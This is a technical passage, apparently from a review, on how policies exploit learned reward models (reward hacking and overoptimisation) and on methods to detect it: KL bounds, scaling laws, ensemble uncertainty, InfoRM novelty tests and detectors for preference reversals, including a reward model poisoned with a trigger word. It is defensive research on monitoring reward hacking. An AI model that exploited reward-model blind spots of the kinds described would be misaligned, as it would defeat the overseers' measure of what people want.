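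The unfavourable theorems allow the reward model to take any shape, including one that is exact everywhere except in a tiny region. A sum of a few wide bumps often can't take that shape, so compression could in principle rule out some of the worst cases. But it can also produce one, as the cup example shows. Suppose empty cups make up 0.1 per cent of the training data and the compressed model is exact for all other states. It gives the empty cup a reward of about −0.03 instead of the recorded −5. This adds only 0.005 to the mean error, yet the policy pours out the water. The proof needs a specially constructed reward model, whereas an inducing-point model makes this kind of error by default wherever the intended reward is far below zero and no inducing point is nearby.

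A reward tree can't rate any state above its best leaf, but this limit doesn't rule out the overestimate the proof needs, which is no larger than roughly the range of the intended reward. A tree that puts a terrible state in its best leaf makes that state as attractive as the best one.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The shift is easiest to calculate for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the original policy is at most

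log n − (n − 1)/n,

which for n = 16 is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The bound is exact if no two responses are ever the same. At the other extreme, a model that always writes the same response does not move at all, whatever n is.

The table compares the bound with a more direct measure of risk. The comparison is for a hypothetical reward model that greatly overrates 0.1 per cent of the original policy's responses, and so picks one of them whenever the n samples include any.

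| Responses n | KL bound, nats | Chance of picking an overrated response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63.2% |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 99.97% |

At the same divergence, the risk can differ greatly between optimisation methods. Raising the share of responses in a region from p to s requires a divergence of at least s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − p)). With 1.84 nats, reinforcement learning could put up to 36 per cent of responses in the overrated region, compared with 1.6 per cent for best-of-16. With 6.9 nats, it could put all of them there.

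In practice, reinforcement learning is much less efficient than this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that it used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. A policy can change its wording in ways that raise the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can substantially change its behaviour. They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare different methods. The reward model's score works better as a common scale, although reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak when the methods were compared this way.

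KL divergence also measures distance from the original policy, not from the reward model's training data. If that data consists of people's comparisons of responses from other language models, the policy may already write unfamiliar responses before its training begins, when the divergence is zero. For robots, small changes in actions can add up to very different states. In such cases, comparing the states the policy visits with those in the training data is more informative. One such measure is the share of time the policy spends in states that were rare in that data.

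### Scaling laws of overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far they could optimise a policy before the intended reward fell. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model and recorded the score the gold model gave it.

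This setup also resembles a distillation experiment, and the gold score shows what happens when a policy exploits the differences between the small model and the large one. The resemblance is imperfect because the small models were trained only on which response the gold model preferred, not on its scores, so part of the gap between the small and large models comes from limited data.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

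R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the loss that eventually overtakes it. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) with a value of α²/(4β). Halving β while keeping α the same therefore doubles the peak score and quadruples the divergence at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

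The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across sizes, and larger models did better because β was smaller. So a smaller reward model can give much the same gains as a larger one early in training and then fail sooner, and a short trial run would not reveal the difference. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

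Gao and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the small model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise varied as much as the gold score, half of any predicted gain would be real. But the gold score would never fall, so something else must cause the peak, such as errors that are larger in the responses that optimisation reaches.

In their experiments, a KL penalty helped no more than stopping early would have, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

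### What later work changed

The original laws didn't give a clear rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. K should therefore grow with log M. A hundred times as much data justifies about 4.6 extra nats, and going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 25 per cent.

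They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each reward model chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. This is strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but log M fitted almost as well as √log M, explaining 99.0 per cent, and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger models trained without label noise, the paper's tests favour √log M.

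The theory behind the formula can understate how bad unfamiliar responses are. It treats each response's reward as an independent random draw, so a response that nobody has compared is on average as good as any other. Under this assumption, a policy that moves to such responses loses its gains but does no worse than before training. In many real tasks, an unfamiliar state can be much worse than average, as the empty cup is. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with people and with trained policies to future work.

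Evidence on the effect of policy size is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak, at around training step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of the run. The two findings may be compatible, because a larger policy could move further in each step, but the paper doesn't identify a mechanism. Whatever the mechanism, a number of training steps that was safe with a small policy may be too many for a larger one.

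### Shortcuts

Reward models overrate unfamiliar responses partly because they learn shortcuts, which are features that accompany preferred responses in the training data but aren't what people want. If raters usually preferred the longer of two answers because it was more complete, a reward model can predict most of their choices from length alone. A policy can then make every answer much longer than those the raters judged, without making it more complete.

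Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied what reward models learn from two sets of human preferences. They trained 25 copies of a one-billion-parameter reward model on different subsets of the data, so that for each preference pair, 20 copies were trained on it and 5 were not. The difference in accuracy on that pair between the two groups shows how much a correct answer depends on having memorised it.

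The first data set contains responses from 21 language models. Apart from how strongly people preferred one response, the strongest influence on memorisation was which language model had written each response. The reward models favoured the styles of popular language models. When people preferred a response from an unpopular language model, the reward models were much less accurate on pairs they hadn't seen. In the second data set, the reward models memorised preferences from people who had joined in a later recruitment wave. We can learn little from either feature about what people want in general.

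On unseen pairs, the reward models relied heavily on simple cues such as length and compliance with the request. They had to memorise the exceptions, including refusals and very short answers. This is worrying for unfamiliar states, because no reward model could have memorised the correct refusal of a new kind of dangerous request. A test set from the same source would reveal little of this problem, since most of its pairs follow the same pattern as the training data.

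The study shows associations rather than causes, and its estimates are noisy because it used only five copies for each unseen pair. A reduced version of the study with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Compression could make the problem worse. For example, SparseRM's selection rule will tend to keep a cue for compliance and drop one for a rare, justified refusal.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, try to train the shortcuts away with a method called PRISM. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, the loss is

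−log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) − λ₁K) + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations between the reward and each shortcut).

K is a weighted average of squared exponential kernels, one for each shortcut. It is close to 1 when the two responses in a pair are alike in length, tone and so on, and close to 0 when they differ. Pairs that the shortcuts can't separate therefore need a larger gap in reward, which encourages the model to learn other differences. The second term discourages rewards that rise or fall with any shortcut across a batch of responses.

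On RewardBench, a PRISM model with 8 billion parameters averaged 87.8 per cent over four categories, compared with 84.7 per cent for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size. (The paper's table lists the Bradley–Terry average as 83.6, but the category scores average 84.7.) On RM-Bench, which includes pairs whose style is misleading, PRISM averaged 71.0 per cent, higher than the twelve other models. But it scored 46.9 per cent on the hardest pairs, worse than guessing and lower than five of those models. The rewards it assigned had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, so removing a correlation on average is evidently not enough to get the hardest pairs right.

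PRISM also corrects only the shortcuts that someone has listed. The listed shortcuts in the experiments include a language model's rating of helpfulness, which is an odd choice because people usually want the reward to depend on helpfulness. Ye and colleagues report that PRISM led to policies with higher win rates than the other reward models did in two tests. The first used best-of-8 sampling, which is mild because it moves a policy by at most 1.2 nats. In the second, they trained policies directly on responses that the reward models had labelled.

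### New objects for a robot

A policy can also reach unfamiliar states because the world has changed. The robot that learned to pack a paintbrush can encounter a dish scrubber without any further training. Optimisation still makes the problem worse, because a planner that compares many objects will pick the one whose reward the model overestimates most.

Amin and colleagues keep the learned reward fixed and change its input. Their method, GIFT, prompts a language model with the human demonstrations and examples of behaviour that people did not prefer, to infer the intention that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, the language model classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to that intention. GIFT replaces a relevant object with the matching object from training, so the reward model scores modelling clay, for example, as if it were a paintbrush.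 It replaces an irrelevant object with a generic distractor.

The researchers tested how often each method predicted which of two robot movements a person would prefer, using four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects and 250 pairs of movements per scene. GIFT beat the next best method by 7 per cent on the two simpler tasks and by 20 per cent on packing a bag and storing items in a drawer. As expected, methods based on appearance or wording misjudged which objects were similar. In the drawer task, they treated a diamond ring as similar to a paper ring but not to a laptop, which is also valuable. Even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the similarity threshold, these methods only traded one kind of mistake for another. GIFT also worked on a real robot arm in two of the tasks.

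The paper proves that the error from replacing an object is small if the language model's similarity score is high. But the proof assumes that objects with a high score deserve similar rewards, and this assumption fails if the language model infers the wrong intention. GIFT does not yet estimate its confidence or abstain from answering, and its experiments used clean text descriptions of the objects rather than camera images.

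GIFT could be useful with a compressed reward model, since it brings unfamiliar states back to the region where the model has evidence. However, it also makes it harder to tell that a state was unfamiliar. A Gaussian process with a visual kernel gives a high variance when its input is modelling clay. If GIFT first replaces the clay with a paintbrush, the variance is low whether or not the replacement was right, so a wrong match can't be detected from the variance.

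## Reading warnings from the reward model itself

A reward model can provide some warning, without new human labels, when a policy reaches states that nobody has judged. Some signals estimate epistemic uncertainty, and others measure novelty, meaning how much an input differs from familiar data. A Gaussian process gives a variance with each prediction, but most other reward models need an extra method to produce either signal.

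### Ensembles, a Bayesian layer and dropout

The most common method is to train several reward models and treat the standard deviation of their scores as the uncertainty. The models should agree on inputs similar to their training data and differ elsewhere. In the simplest version, each model is a full network with its own random seed, sometimes trained on its own resample of the comparisons.

An ensemble needs fewer computing resources if its members share most of the network. An adapter ensemble gives each member its own LoRA adapter. A rank-16 adapter has less than 1 per cent as many parameters as the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix it corrects, but the whole network still has to run once per adapter. An ensemble of small heads runs the network only once, because every head takes the same frozen embedding as input. Fu and Xue report in their review of earlier work that adapters were more effective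 than linear heads against overoptimisation. One likely reason is that information missing from the shared embedding is unavailable to every head.

Reward heads can disagree about features that did not vary in their training comparisons. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for how complete a response is and one for how much it discusses chemicals. People compare 100 pairs of responses that differ by 1 in completeness and not at all in chemical content, and prefer the more complete response 88 times. Three linear heads trained on these comparisons all end up with a weight near 2 on completeness. The comparisons contain no evidence about the weight on chemicals, so each head keeps its random starting value, say −1, 0 and 1. A complete response that doesn't discuss chemicals, with the embedding (1, 0), gets a reward near 2 from every head. A response that discusses chemicals but scores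 zero on completeness, with the embedding (0, 1), gets rewards of −1, 0 and 1, which have a standard deviation of 1.

The warning therefore depends on the random starting weights. If training also shrinks the weights towards zero, all the heads give the chemical response a reward near 0 and the warning disappears. The loss in *RewardUQ* instead has an optional penalty that pulls each head towards its own starting weights.

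A Bayesian linear layer gets a similar result from a single set of weights. It keeps a table of how much evidence the comparisons provide in each direction of the embedding,

H = λI + Σ (z(A) − z(B)) (z(A) − z(B))ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength of the regularisation. The uncertainty of a response with embedding z is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

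With λ = 1, the 100 comparisons give H a value of 101 for completeness, 1 for chemicals, and zero elsewhere. So u is 1/√101, or about 0.10, for the complete response and 1.0 for the chemical response.

The exact formula multiplies each comparison's contribution by P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability of the choice, because a comparison with a predictable answer provides little information. Here, including this factor would raise the uncertainty for completeness from 0.10 to about 0.3. *RewardUQ* leaves it out because it changes whenever the fitted weights change, so including it would mean recalculating the whole sum as new comparisons arrive. Without the factor, u does not depend on what people chose, just as a Gaussian process's variance does not depend on the observed values.

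The layer also needs more storage than the reward it monitors. For an embedding of 3,584 numbers, such as Gemma-2-9B's, the linear reward has 3,584 weights and H has 12.8 million entries, which is still small compared with the language model's nine billion parameters.

The main weakness is that u depends on a response only through its embedding. Suppose a response recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine, but its embedding is (1, 0), the same as that of a harmless complete answer. Its uncertainty is 0.10, even if the response is new in ways the embedding doesn't reflect. Similarly, a Gaussian process's uncertainty doesn't depend on a feature with zero weight, such as the temperature of the spilled drink. Compression can add to this problem by removing more information. For example, a Bayesian layer on SparseRM's 256 selected numbers would give no warning of a concept that those numbers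 don't reflect.

Dropout is another way to get several scores from one model. It sets a random selection of the network's internal numbers to zero, and engineers normally use it only during training. If they leave it on and score the same response 20 times, they can use the spread of the 20 scores as the uncertainty. For a linear layer with weights w and a dropout rate p, the variance of the scores is

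p/(1 − p) × Σ (wᵢzᵢ)².

Suppose the weights are 2 for completeness and 0 for chemicals, and the dropout rate is 10 per cent. The familiar complete response has a standard deviation of 0.67, while the unfamiliar chemical response has a standard deviation of 0. More comparisons would not reduce the 0.67, because it depends on the size of the weight, not the amount of evidence.

| Method | Uncertainty, complete response | Uncertainty, chemical response |
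|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear layer | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Three heads kept near their starting weights | near 0 | 1.00 |
| Three heads shrunk towards zero | near 0 | near 0 |
| Dropout at a rate of 10% | 0.67 | 0 |

Real uses of dropout are less extreme than this example. In *RewardUQ*, dropout is applied to a fine-tuned language model, whose final layer already has weights in every direction. But the example shows that the spread under dropout measures how much a score relies on particular internal numbers, which doesn't necessarily reflect how little data there is. Reward models that predict a variance along with the reward, such as PURM, mainly estimate how noisy people's judgements are, so they don't show where data is scarce by themselves either.

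### Why ensemble rewards need centring

Comparisons don't determine the additive constant in a reward, so each member of an ensemble can end up with a different one. Suppose three members give response A the rewards 1, 6 and −4, and response B the rewards 0, 5 and −5. All three rate A 1 higher than B, so they agree about which response is better and by how much. But the standard deviation of each response's rewards is 5, which would hide any real disagreement.

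To prevent this, *RewardUQ* penalises (r(A) + r(B))², averaged over the training pairs. A member incurs no penalty if it gives A +0.5 and B −0.5. If every member does so, the gap stays at 1 and the standard deviation falls to 0. The paper calls this penalty a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

The penalty applies only to training pairs. On an unfamiliar prompt, the members' constants may differ again, so a wide spread might reflect only different zero points for that prompt. Anyone choosing between two responses can avoid the problem by calculating the standard deviation of the gap r(A) − r(B) across the members, because the constants cancel in the gap.

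With the Bayesian layer, as with a Gaussian process, two rewards can each have wide error bars even when the gap between them has little uncertainty. Two answers to a question about chemicals might have embeddings of (0.4, 1) and (0, 1), where the first number represents completeness and the second represents chemical content. With a weight of 2 on completeness, their rewards differ by 0.8. Each reward has an uncertainty of 1.0. *RewardUQ* uses half the uncertainty for its error bars, so they would extend 0.5 on either side of each reward and overlap. The uncertainty of the gap is only 0.04, because both answers have the same chemical content and its uncertainty cancels.

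That small figure holds only if completeness matters equally in every question. When a user asks how to make a poison, the more complete answer is worse, and only the separate uncertainties show that the topic is new. A monitor can log both kinds of uncertainty with almost no extra overhead.

### How the methods compare

*RewardUQ*, which appeared in February 2026, compared an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight adapters, dropout with 20 scores per response, and the Bayesian linear layer. Each method started from either a general-purpose Qwen3 language model with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 0.6 to 8 billion, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers ran adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation required. They trained on three sets of comparisons, UltraFeedback (about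 62,000), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000), and tested on RewardBench.

The measure closest to silent failure is the confident-false rate, the share of all test pairs that a model ranks wrongly with error bars that don't overlap. For its overall ranking, the paper combines the number of confident mistakes, CF, with the number of confident correct predictions, CT:

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T),

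where T and F are the total numbers of correct and wrong predictions. Suppose a model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, 500 of them confidently, and makes 40 of its 200 mistakes confidently. Its score is 0.48. A model with the same accuracy, 600 confident correct predictions and 83 confident mistakes also scores 0.48. For detecting silent failures the second model is much worse, so the confident-false rate is a better guide than the overall score.

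The Bayesian layer had the best overall score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of starting model had the largest effects. The Bayesian layer and the small heads can't change the embedding, and they worked much better on a Skywork model than on a general-purpose one. Adapters and dropout, which also train the underlying network, did better than those two on general-purpose models. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so their results may understate how well the low-compute methods can work.

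Returns diminished as model size increased, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The rate of confident mistakes fell more slowly than the rate of confident correct predictions rose. The paper plots these rates but doesn't tabulate them, so the trend is easier to cite than the exact values.

Good calibration offers only limited reassurance about the model's error bars. The paper converts them into bounds on the probability that people prefer A. If A's reward is 0.8 higher than the alternative's and each reward has an error bar of ±0.5, the gap is between −0.2 and 1.8, so the probability lies between 45 and 86 per cent. The calibration error of these bounds was mostly below 0.04. But calibration error only penalises bounds that exclude the true frequency, so a model whose bounds were always 0 and 100 per cent would have no error.

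Based on these results, if a compressed reward model is a small head, its embedding should come from a network already trained to predict preferences. The head's error bar will then reflect only the comparisons used to train the head, not any mistakes the network learned earlier from millions of pairs, because those mistakes are part of the embedding.

The study did not train a policy against any of these models, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation and explains as a way to isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates. RewardBench is a fixed set of responses, none from a policy trained to score highly on the model under test. Such training favours responses with high rewards, and if it also avoids uncertain ones, it will favour responses the model confidently overrates. The confident-false rate on a fixed test set therefore probably underestimates the rate on responses from a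 trained policy.

### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement between ensemble members gives no warning of a mistake they all make. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced overoptimisation, and that they worked better when the members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in their fine-tuning seed. But even separately pretrained members had similar error patterns, and the policy exploited some mistakes that all of them made.

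Later results are similar. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a language model on other models' judgements of its solutions, with no answer key. The reward rose more smoothly with several evaluators than with one. But after some initial progress, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, still fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with one evaluator.

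The mathematics of why this happens is simple. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J members whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Then

variance of the average score's error = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

Disagreement here means the variance of the members' scores for a response. The effective number of members, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), is the number of independent members whose average would be equally accurate. The table uses four members and σ = 1.

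| Average correlation ρ | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

As the errors of an ensemble's members become more alike, their average gets worse and the members disagree less. To a team that monitors only disagreement, the ensemble with the largest errors would look the most reliable.

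When Afrin and Shihab tested real reward models, four members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to the middle row. At that correlation, adding more members could never raise the effective number above 1.8. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because they measured errors against the score of another learned model. They prove that random noise in such a reference score looks exactly like an error shared by every member, which makes the correlation seem higher than it is.

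They also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. Suppose five reward models all give a polite but incorrect answer a reward of 3. People might also give it 3, in which case all five models are right, or they might give it −1, in which case all five are too high by 4. The scores and anything calculated from them are the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence about quality or an extra assumption about the errors.

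Shared errors matter more when the ensemble searches through more responses. Suppose it picks the response with the highest average score out of K, and the errors in that average have variance v and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Apart from any constant offset for the prompt, it then overrates the winner by at most √(2v log K) in expectation. Four independent members would halve this bound compared with one model, but four members worth only 1.5 independent ones would reduce it by 18 per cent.

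Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 solutions to each GSM8K test problem. Choosing the solution with the highest average score gave a correct one for 10 per cent of the problems, although about 37 per cent had a correct solution among the 32. This was 2.8 percentage points better than using the typical single model (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging also clearly reduced how much the chosen solution was overrated. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not give measurably better choices. The language model that wrote the solutions solved only 3 per cent of the problems per attempt, so the size of these effects may not carry over to stronger models.

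In an ensemble of compressed reward models, the source of the members matters more than their number. If an engineer distils five small networks from one full model, all five inherit the full model's generalisation error, and their disagreement reflects only compression error. Members trained separately on human comparisons are better, and results from Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that they should be pretrained separately too. Using reward models from different developers is an obvious way to do this, but there is little evidence on how well it works. The two-member ensembles in Afrin and Shihab's main comparison came from a single model family, so that comparison doesn't test whether mixing families helps.

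Even when the models in an ensemble don't share errors, their disagreement may be a weak guide to where they are wrong. Afrin and Shihab cite 2022 work by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to the errors of language reward models. Choosing new comparisons by that uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random.

### Measuring novelty with InfoRM

Novelty tests measure how far an input lies from familiar ones, without using the reward. Distances in a language model's embedding are hard to interpret because the embedding also records topic, wording and much else unrelated to quality. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces InfoRM, a reward model trained to keep little in its representation except what predicts preferences.

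InfoRM converts each response into a random latent vector s, with a mean and variance that the network computes, and then calculates the reward from s. Training maximises

log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − β × (KL divergence for A + KL divergence for B),

where each KL divergence compares the distribution of s with a fixed standard Gaussian. The more s depends on the response, the larger this penalty, so the model has an incentive to keep only information that improves its predictions of human choices.

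To test for novelty, Miao and colleagues take responses from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of their latent vectors. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new response is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

This measures distance relative to how much the reference responses vary in each direction. Suppose s has two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. A response 1 unit from the mean along the first coordinate has D² = 1, while a response 1 unit from the mean along the second has D² = 25.

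If the reference vectors are Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as s has coordinates. The p-value is the probability that a reference response would lie at least as far out as the response being tested. With two coordinates it equals exp(−D²/2), which gives 0.61 for the response along the wide coordinate and about 0.000004 for the one along the narrow coordinate. The test flags a response if its p-value is below a threshold such as 0.01. The severity measure, MOP, is the share of the policy's responses that the test flags. Even an unchanged policy would have a MOP of about 1 per cent at this threshold.

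The researchers tested the method on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 data sets. Responses that exploited the reward model usually lay far from the reference responses, while other responses from the trained policy stayed close. Euclidean and cosine distances in the same latent space separated the two groups poorly. During training against an ordinary reward model, MOP started low and then rose sharply.

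However, GPT-4 labelled which responses exploited the reward model, using a list of known patterns such as excessive caution, answers that miss the point, and repetition. The results therefore support InfoRM as a detector of familiar kinds of overoptimisation. If GPT-4 missed a new kind, the test would count it as normal, even though a warning would be most useful in that case.

Like KL divergence, this distance is measured from the policy's earlier responses, so it can be small for responses that were already unfamiliar to the reward model. A team could cover this case by adding a second reference set of responses from the reward model's training comparisons.

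InfoRM is itself a form of compression, so it can discard a warning sign along with irrelevant detail. If no comparison in the training data depended on whether a response gave a dangerous dose, the penalty encourages the model to leave doses out of s. A response with a dangerous dose could then have an ordinary reward and distance. However, InfoRM ranked pairs from four unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a standard reward model with every language model tested, by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. Discarding information therefore seems to have helped more than it hurt on those benchmarks.

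An engineer can't simply add the same test to an existing reward model. In a standard reward model's latent space, Miao and colleagues found many outliers that GPT-4 did not label as exploitative, and they restrict their method to InfoRM's latent space.

A reward model can be correct about a novel state. In the cup example, the linear reward gives an empty cup −5, the same value people recorded for it. If the training data contain equal numbers of upright cups and slight spills, the empty cup is seven standard deviations from their mean, so any novelty test would flag it even though its reward is correct.

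### Preferences that change with the wording

A reward model can also make a mistake on an input that looks ordinary. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives an example in which someone says they feel better when drunk. One answer suggests breathing exercises or mindfulness instead of alcohol, and the other expresses pleasure that the person enjoys drinking. The reward model correctly scored the first answer higher. GPT-4o then reworded both answers without changing their advice or making the wording seem unusual to a reader, and the reward model scored the second answer higher.

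The paper creates such reversals in three ways. It finds the words that most affect the reward and has GPT-4o rewrite them until the preference flips. It adds a reassuring sentence to the worse answer and a cautionary one to the better answer. It also tests a reward model poisoned so that a single trigger word in the prompt reverses its preferences.

To detect these reversals, the researchers convert the reward model's hidden states at layer 12 into features with a sparse autoencoder, as in SparseRM. They average each feature over the words of a response and take the absolute difference between the two responses in a pair. They then train a small classifier on these differences to tell altered pairs from the originals. This requires no new human labels, because the altered pairs are generated automatically on the assumption that people's preferences stay the same. Unlike an ensemble or a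 distance measure, however, the classifier needs examples of the failure to train on.

The table shows the classifier's percentage accuracy on reworded pairs using the sparse features and using the ordinary hidden states. Anthropic HH is a set of human preferences about harmless responses.

| Reward model | Anthropic HH, hidden states | Anthropic HH, sparse features | TruthfulQA, hidden states | TruthfulQA, sparse features |
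|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 50.9 | 94.6 | 68.1 | 85.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B | 56.1 | 94.9 | 72.0 | 87.3 |
| Beaver 7B | 54.1 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 78.6 |
| Poisoned model 7B | 51.4 | 92.7 | 81.6 | 95.6 |

The sparse features make a large difference on Anthropic HH, where a classifier using the hidden states does little better than guessing. The gain is smaller on TruthfulQA, perhaps partly because the researchers trained the autoencoders on Anthropic HH. Added sentences were easier to detect. For the poisoned model's trigger, detection accuracy on Anthropic HH was 92.7 per cent with the sparse features, compared with 54.3 per cent with the hidden states.

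These accuracies probably overstate how well the detector would work as an alarm. The classifier learned to separate reworded pairs from untouched ones, so it may partly be recognising GPT-4o's rewriting style, which would also appear in harmless rewordings. Failures are also rarer in practice than in the test. If one pair in a hundred has an unstable preference and the detector correctly classifies 94 per cent of both stable and unstable pairs, only about 14 per cent of its alarms will be correct. That rate may be acceptable for choosing which pairs to show to people, but not for rejecting responses automatically.

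Detecting an altered pair was also easier than correcting its ranking. For the Llama model on Anthropic HH, detection was 94.6 per cent accurate, but the paper's two repair methods restored the right preference in only 29.5 and 20.5 per cent of reworded pairs.

The test includes only pairs that the reward model originally ranked correctly, so it provides no evidence about mistakes that persist under every wording. If a reward model always ranks the more obliging answer to a dangerous request higher, rewording may never change that incorrect ranking.

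A detector built for a full reward model may not work on its compressed version, because compression changes the hidden states. A distilled network has different hidden states altogether, so it needs its own autoencoder and classifier. An engineer can still reuse the altered pairs, scoring them with both models to find out whether compression has made the preferences less stable. The paper leaves monitoring during policy training to future work, so it is also unknown whether the features would warn of overoptimisation before it becomes severe.

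## Checking against the full model and fresh human judgements

Finding silent failures requires evidence from outside the compressed model. The full reward model is the easiest source because it can score thousands of outputs without human help, but comparing against it reveals only compression error. Finding generalisation error requires fresh human judgements. People can label only a small share of a policy's outputs, so those outputs need to be chosen carefully.

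### Comparing rankings on the policy's own outputs

The comparison should use outputs from the policy trained on the compressed model, because that policy reaches the states that the compressed model scores too highly. For a language model, an engineer might take 1,000 prompts, sample a few responses to each from the trained policy and a few from the reference policy, and score them all with both reward models. For a robot, the outputs would be short clips that begin in the same state. The main result is the share of output pairs that the two models rank in opposite orders.

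The mean difference between the scores is a poor substitute. It can be large when no decision changes, for instance if the compressed model scores every state 3 points higher than the full model does. It can also be tiny when the compressed model overrates a rare state, such as the empty cup, by enough to change the policy.

Pairs with one response from each policy are worth counting separately. Suppose the compressed model scores the trained policy's response higher for 95 per cent of prompts, but the full model does so for only 60 per cent. Some of the apparent improvement then comes from compression error.

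The size of each reversal matters too. Suppose the full model gives four responses the rewards 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and −1.0. If the compressed model picks the second, the loss in full-model reward is 0.1, and if it picks the fourth, the loss is 3.0. Both count as one changed choice, so an engineer who plans to use best-of-n sampling should also report the average loss.

GPIRL and similar methods never produce a full model, so an engineer can fit a second version with many more inducing points and use it in the full model's place.

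Perfect agreement between the two models doesn't clear the policy, because both may treat a scalding drink as a cold one.

### Distances that ignore constants and shaping

When rewards add up over many steps, two reward functions can differ at every step and still favour the same behaviour. The usual cause is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. With γ close to 1, the agent gains on entering a state roughly what it loses on leaving it. Over a long run, shaping changes the total reward by an amount that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. A network distilled on the full model's scores should reproduce any shaping in them. Shaping is more of a problem when engineers fit the compressed model separately to the same human data.

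Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that removes shaping before it compares two rewards. It replaces each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the average runs over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any shaping term cancels in this sum. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

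√((1 − ρ) / 2).

Correlation ignores constants and positive rescaling. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

The answer depends heavily on which transitions are chosen. The table applies the last formula to the cup example, ignoring shaping. The full model gives a reward of −1 for the upright cup, −2 for the slight spill and −5 for the empty cup. The compressed model gives the same rewards except for the empty cup, where it gives −0.03. Upright cups and slight spills each make up half of the remaining states.

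| Share of empty cups in the comparison | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 10% | −0.32 | 0.81 |
| One third | −0.71 | 0.93 |

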